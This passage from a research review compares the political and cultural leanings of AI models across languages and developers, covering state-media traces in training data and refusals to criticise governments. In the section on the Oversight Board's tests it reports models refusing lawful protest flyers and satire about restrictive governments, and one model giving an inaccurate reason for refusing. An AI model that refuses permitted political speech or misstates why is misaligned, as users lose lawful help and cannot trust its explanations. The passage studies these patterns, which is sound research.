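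A few subjects account for much of the gap. The models and the Americans both rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the gap came from statements about avoiding harm to others, which the models and the Americans rated especially highly. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may produce this pattern, and that Chinese models may acquire American values through training on English text and on American models' outputs.

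The main analysis of the World Values Survey leaves out five models because they refused some of the questions. The researchers also chose questions about ethics, partly because the survey has no responses from China to some questions about political regimes and security. Their result is therefore compatible with the refusals and deflections that other researchers found when they asked Chinese models about Chinese politics.

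*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on the dimensions of Geert Hofstede's framework for comparing national cultures. Qwen closely matched Chinese values on every dimension, including acceptance of hierarchy. DeepSeek resembled the American models on hierarchy and scored highest of all the models on indulgence. But the researchers prompted each model in its "native" language, so Qwen's result could come from the use of Chinese as much as from Alibaba's choices.

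*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) tested Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. It used the World Values Survey to compare the models with women and men rather than with different countries, and all four were slightly closer to women's values. It also had the models vote as delegates on 5,602 United Nations resolutions from 1946 to 2012. Qwen and DeepSeek agreed with China less often than chance would predict. Gemini, an American model, agreed with the United States less than with 180 of the other delegations. Historical votes are weak evidence of views on family or religion, but these results don't suggest that models automatically side with their developers' countries.

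### Averages and imitation

A national average can hide disagreement within a country. Suppose half a country rates abortion 1 (never justifiable), the other half rates it 10, and a model always answers 5. The model's answer is close to the national average of 5.5 but far from everyone's actual answer. The Wasserstein distance captures this gap because it measures how far, on average, answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Half would have to move 4 points and half 5, an average of 4.5. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 9, gives 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

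Czolgowski and Iyasele used this distance to compare Google's Gemma 3 12B, Poland's Bielik 11B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B with 63 groups of people, defined by sex, age, education and country (the United States, Poland or China). None of the models was closest to its home country. Qwen's distance from the Chinese groups was 0.436, the largest for any model and country. Qwen was by far the smallest of the three models, so this result may reflect limited ability as much as culture.

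That study told each model whom to imitate, which is a different task from answering by default. A model that can reproduce elderly Chinese people's views on religion might still give an American answer when the user doesn't mention China. Tao and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt brought later GPT models closer to its people's values for 71% to 81% of countries. But Haslett and colleagues found that telling a model it was Chinese or American raised its similarity to people from that country by only about 0.04 on the World Values Survey questions, far too little to close a gap of 0.30.

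Fine-tuning can help more, but it may shift the mismatch to other groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples for the five groups it had imitated worst. This took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor and reduced the mismatch by 16.8%. The worst-matched groups were elderly Americans before the training and elderly Chinese people afterwards. A developer that wanted its model to reflect one country's values could probably make progress with little data and computing time, but would have to check how the training changed the model's answers for everyone else.

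### The same issues in English and Chinese

Another way to experiment within a single model is to ask the same question in different languages. The model presumably draws more on what it learned from text in the language of the question. But post-training may also differ between languages, so a change in the answers does not by itself show that pretraining caused it.

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) tested two American and two Chinese models. They took 60 political issues, half about each country, from about 13,400 American and Chinese news articles. The issues included gun violence in the United States and censorship in China's entertainment industry. They combined each issue with 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss, in three framings and in both English and Chinese, for a total of 36,000 prompts per model.

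Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text's stance on the issue on a scale from only positive to only negative. The table shows the percentage of texts that were mostly or only positive minus the percentage that were mostly or only negative.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
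| Llama 3.3 70B | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen 3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On China issues, switching from English to Chinese made the texts more favourable by an average of 34 points. The average difference between the Chinese and American developers' models was 17 points. GPT-4o-mini was more favourable in Chinese than either Chinese model was in English. OpenAI is not known to want its model to praise China to Chinese speakers, so a more likely cause is the model's training text, which may include Chinese state media.

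On US issues, the developers' countries mattered more. The American models were 21 points more favourable than the Chinese ones on average. Switching to Chinese made the American models slightly more favourable and the Chinese models less favourable.

These net scores are a rough guide to how a model treats a country, because praising an issue doesn't always mean praising the country it concerns. One of the "US issues" is that China and Russia are strengthening their ties in opposition to the United States. A text that welcomes this counts as positive, even though it isn't pro-American.

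Lim and Röttger avoid this problem by comparing the full spread of stances on each issue. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Rozado used to compare models' wording with politicians' speech. The average divergence was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models, so by this measure language mattered only about a fifth more. Lim and Röttger caution that they can't separate the effect of the developer's country from the effect of differences in training data.

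### English, Spanish and French

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models on the Political Compass in three languages, submitting each statement separately and running the whole test four times. The table shows how far each model moved from its English position. Negative numbers mean a move to the left on the economic scale and towards libertarianism on the social scale.

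| Model | Spanish, economic | Spanish, social | French, economic | French, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | +0.64 | +4.78 | +4.18 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −1.46 | −0.94 | −2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | −0.58 | −1.72 | −0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.00 | −0.41 | +0.31 | −0.63 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.21 | −1.31 | −2.04 |

The models scored on the economic left in every language, and only GPT-3.5 in French scored outside the libertarian half of the social scale. Their order changed more, with four or five of the ten pairs of models swapping places when the language changed from English to Spanish or French, although some of these models had nearly equal scores in English.

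The official Spanish and French questionnaires might differ in meaning from the English one, so the researchers also tested new translations made with DeepL. Thirteen of the original differences between languages had been robust to the choice of questions, and twelve of them remained robust in the same direction with the new translations. Poor official translations therefore can't explain the overall pattern.

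Rewording the questions had a larger effect. When the researchers paraphrased the questionnaires by translating them into German and back, GPT-3.5's economic shift of 2.13 points in Spanish disappeared, and four of the five models moved clearly to the left in Spanish. A different political quiz also produced differences between languages, but not always in the same models or directions.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that no language moves all the models in the same way. That is true of the full set, but on the social scale the four models other than GPT-3.5 all became more libertarian in both Spanish and French, including with the new translations and the paraphrases. Several of these shifts are small, but their common direction suggests a shared cause, possibly the training text, more than separate decisions by OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral.

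Another study, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite, used voting advice questionnaires and found very few significant differences across five Western European languages. The language of the question may therefore matter less for concrete policies than for the broad propositions of the Political Compass.

### Language compared with developer

Three of these studies allow a comparison of the two effects. Each row of the table has its own units, so the numbers can only be compared within a row.

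| Study and measure | Effect of language | Effect of developer |
|---|---|---|
| Haslett and colleagues, World Values Survey: gain in similarity when language or developer matches the respondents' country | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| Haslett and colleagues, Moral Foundations Questionnaire: same measure | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Lim and Röttger: average divergence in stance | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues, economic scale: average distance | 0.83 | 0.81 |
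| Levy Yeyati and colleagues, social scale: average distance | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The last two rows, calculated from the published positions of GPT-5.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large, compare the average distance between languages for the same model with the average distance between models in the same language. Mistral accounts for much of the language effect, and three models are too few to say whether other developers' models would show the same pattern.

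Language had at least as large an effect as the developer in every row, but the difference ranged from almost none to about fivefold. The difference was greatest in Haslett and colleagues' results, where both effects were tiny compared with the models' general closeness to Americans. A Russian study also found that the language of the question mattered more than the choice of model, according to the Russian magazine *Profile* (2026). But the developer can still matter, since the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT reproduced the Russian context more accurately than others in that study.

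Comparisons that change the language and the developer together can greatly exaggerate the developer's influence. In Lim and Röttger's results on China issues, DeepSeek writing in Chinese was 45 points more favourable than GPT-4o-mini writing in English. The gap was 4 points when both wrote in English and 10 when both wrote in Chinese. Buyl and colleagues' comparison of American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese has the same weakness.

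## State media in shared training data

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, though no American developer has said that it wants its chatbot to praise the Chinese government. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that Chinese state media in the training data is a cause. If they are right, the Chinese government has helped to create a political lean in models it doesn't control.

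### Looking for state media in training data

Waight and colleagues started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains about 531,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from China's central government. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

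The researchers compared the state-coordinated articles with the 189.5 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if its five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of an article. Two research assistants checked pairs just above this threshold. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

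About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) reported that state-scripted news was 41 times as common in the data as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares passages copied from state-scripted news anywhere on the web with pages from Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues also searched for passages that overlapped with Wikipedia's text, the ratio was 12 to 1.

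OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so researchers looked for traces of it in the companies' models. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and gave five models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases almost exactly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. Their training data therefore probably included such material, but the test can't show how much or whether it affected the models' political answers.

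*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, reports higher completion rates for newer models. The researchers allowed these models longer answers and told them to continue the text without comment, so the new procedure may explain some of the increase.

### Training a model on scripted news

Waight and colleagues tested whether state media can change a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted but still state-controlled news, and a third on other Chinese web pages from CulturaX. All three then received the same post-training in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the three versions' answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training.

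When asked in Chinese, the model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons. Two equally favourable models would each win 50%. An answer could win by being slightly less critical, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of the answers praised Beijing.

The differences were easier to see after training on 64,000 documents. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

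All three kinds of Chinese text made the model more favourable to the government, so the lean could also come from text other than state scripts. Scripted news had the largest effect. Differences in subject matter are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers matched the scripted and unscripted articles by topic, year and length.

This is good evidence that state-scripted text can cause a political lean, but the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. The last part of the retrained Llama's pretraining used only scripted news, and models tend to retain recent material better. In CulturaX, by contrast, matching documents make up less than 2% of the Chinese text. Llama 2 is also a small, old model, and its training data had little other Chinese text to dilute the propaganda. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but that doesn't show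 how a much larger model would respond to a realistic mixture of training data.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

The retrained Llama changed most when it answered in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, they should also be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked four models the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that the judge saw each pair in one language. The judge found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 3, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus 3.

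AI models judged these pairs, and people who judged a smaller set reached similar results. Nine research assistants chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as the more positive one 75.3% of the time when the question concerned China, and 52.8% of the time when it didn't, so the difference wasn't just a general tendency to be more positive in Chinese. The gap also appeared when the researchers used questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

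State media is only one possible explanation for the gap. People writing in Chinese may view China more favourably than people writing in English do. Censorship removes criticism from the Chinese web, which could produce a favourable lean even if the government published nothing. Post-training might also make a model more guarded in Chinese.

Bladon and Bent found that Qwen 2.5 favoured China only after post-training. This is also some evidence against the state-media explanation, since the base version was presumably trained on plenty of Chinese state media. But a model could favour neither side in a dispute between countries and still describe China's institutions in official language.

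The models in the Nature paper are now old. *Model Audit*, another page on the companion site, reports that nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, are also more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese. The researchers changed the method by using six AI judges and dropping any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini refused 23.8% of the questions, so its result is based on fewer of them.

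DeepSeek V4 Pro had a fairly small gap, with its Chinese answers about China winning 59% of the comparisons. This is because its English answers were already strongly favourable to the Chinese government. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by also comparing different models in the same language. It combines the results with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength such that:

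probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China was about 40 times the average, so it would give the more favourable answer in about 40 of 41 comparisons with an average competitor. Web text shared by all the developers can't explain so large a difference. DeepSeek may have used more Chinese text, and China's content rules also give it a reason to favour the government.

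### Press freedom in 37 countries

Waight and colleagues then checked whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government could strongly influence the text in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

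In countries with little press freedom, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. For the freest countries, the two Claude models showed almost no difference, and the GPT models were slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern did not appear in answers to questions about the United States and China in the same languages, so it is unlikely that the models are simply more positive in languages such as Turkmen.

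The result is still a correlation. Countries with less press freedom may also have less text online, with government sites supplying a larger share of it even without much censorship. Only ten of the 37 countries fall in the index's two lowest categories, so a few of them could strongly affect the result. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship for newer models, although DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5%.

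Finding state media text directly in other languages' training data would be stronger evidence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles that researchers could use to search for it.

### Refusing to criticise governments

A model can also help an authoritarian government by refusing to criticise it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports tests for such refusals in ten models from six developers. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funded.

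In March 2026 the Board asked the models, in English and from Australia, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders. Half the requests concerned Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other half concerned Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or rarely enforce them. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive group and 14% of those about the freer group. The Board gives separate figures for eight of the models:

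| Model | Refusals, freer group | Refusals, restrictive group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The Board calls this problem censorship-by-proxy, because the model extends one country's restrictions to users in another. Someone organising a lawful protest in Brisbane against the Saudi government, for example, might not get help with a flyer. Such restrictions are also hard to notice because, as Liu and colleagues point out, only the user sees a chatbot's refusal, whereas outsiders can find and count deleted social media posts.

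Censorship-by-proxy can occur in a model that hasn't absorbed propaganda. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, but only one of its 31 yes-or-no opinions about China's leaders and institutions was favourable. Llama 4 Maverick also refused all five flyers, yet it said no whenever it answered a question about whether to support a restrictive government. If these models had refused because they absorbed Beijing's view of Xi, they should have defended him more often.

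Caution is a better explanation. The models were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments than against freer ones. When they said this, their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of cases for restrictive governments and 12% for freer ones. They also generally refused to write flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to bring people onto the street.

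Models usually learn this kind of caution in post-training, although they must first learn from their training text that criticising the Thai king can lead to prison. The Board doesn't settle on a cause or rule out deliberate restrictions. The models' own explanations are unreliable evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it couldn't criticise any political leader, but it produced every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles III.

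Local law doesn't fully explain the refusals either. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive countries. The pattern was clearest in Anthropic's two models, which may have been cautious about anything connected with tensions between Taiwan and China.

The overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Only 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten places into two groups of five would separate the refusal rates at least as well. Results for individual leaders are much less certain, because the Board requested each flyer only five times. A model that refused half of requests at random would refuse at least four out of five about 19% of the time, so the difference between Gemini 3 Pro's three refusals for Xi and four for the Saudi crown prince could easily be due to chance.

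The Board also used APIs, switched off the hosting companies' additional filters, and told the models to follow instructions exactly, so users of the consumer apps may see more refusals than the Board did. Developers have replaced several of these models since March.

### What the differences between developers imply

Like their competitors, the newer Gemini and Grok models in *Model Audit* were more favourable to China in Chinese. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Board's requests for political criticism. The language gap appears in models from every developer tested, while censorship-by-proxy varies greatly. This fits the idea that the language gap comes mainly from widely shared text and censorship-by-proxy from each developer's post-training. The two projects tested different model versions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

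Google's results also suggest that company policy alone doesn't determine refusals. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive countries and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, so the difference probably comes from how Google trained or configured the two models.

If these explanations are right, censorship-by-proxy should be easier to correct than the influence of state media. A developer could add examples of lawful criticism of many governments to its post-training data, then check that refusals no longer depend on the country. Removing state media from the training data would require finding copied passages across millions of pages. A company could instead translate every question into English before answering, but Waight and colleagues warn that this would hide the gap between languages without removing the influence that causes it.

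Tests of political balance can miss both problems. Anthropic's 94% score for even-handedness came from comparing responses to opposing requests. The test did not compare responses to the same request made in two languages or about two governments.

Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that neither project shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, but they worry that governments now have a reason to publish text for AI developers to collect. State outlets have an advantage here because they often keep their articles free, while some independent publishers restrict access or sue AI companies. The researchers expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other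 training text.

A developer could measure how much state media affects a model by pretraining two small models on the same data, except with the matching documents removed for one of them, and giving both the same post-training. If both models were equally favourable to China in Chinese, the copied state text would not explain the language gap. Ordinary Chinese writing or the absence of censored criticism would be more likely causes.
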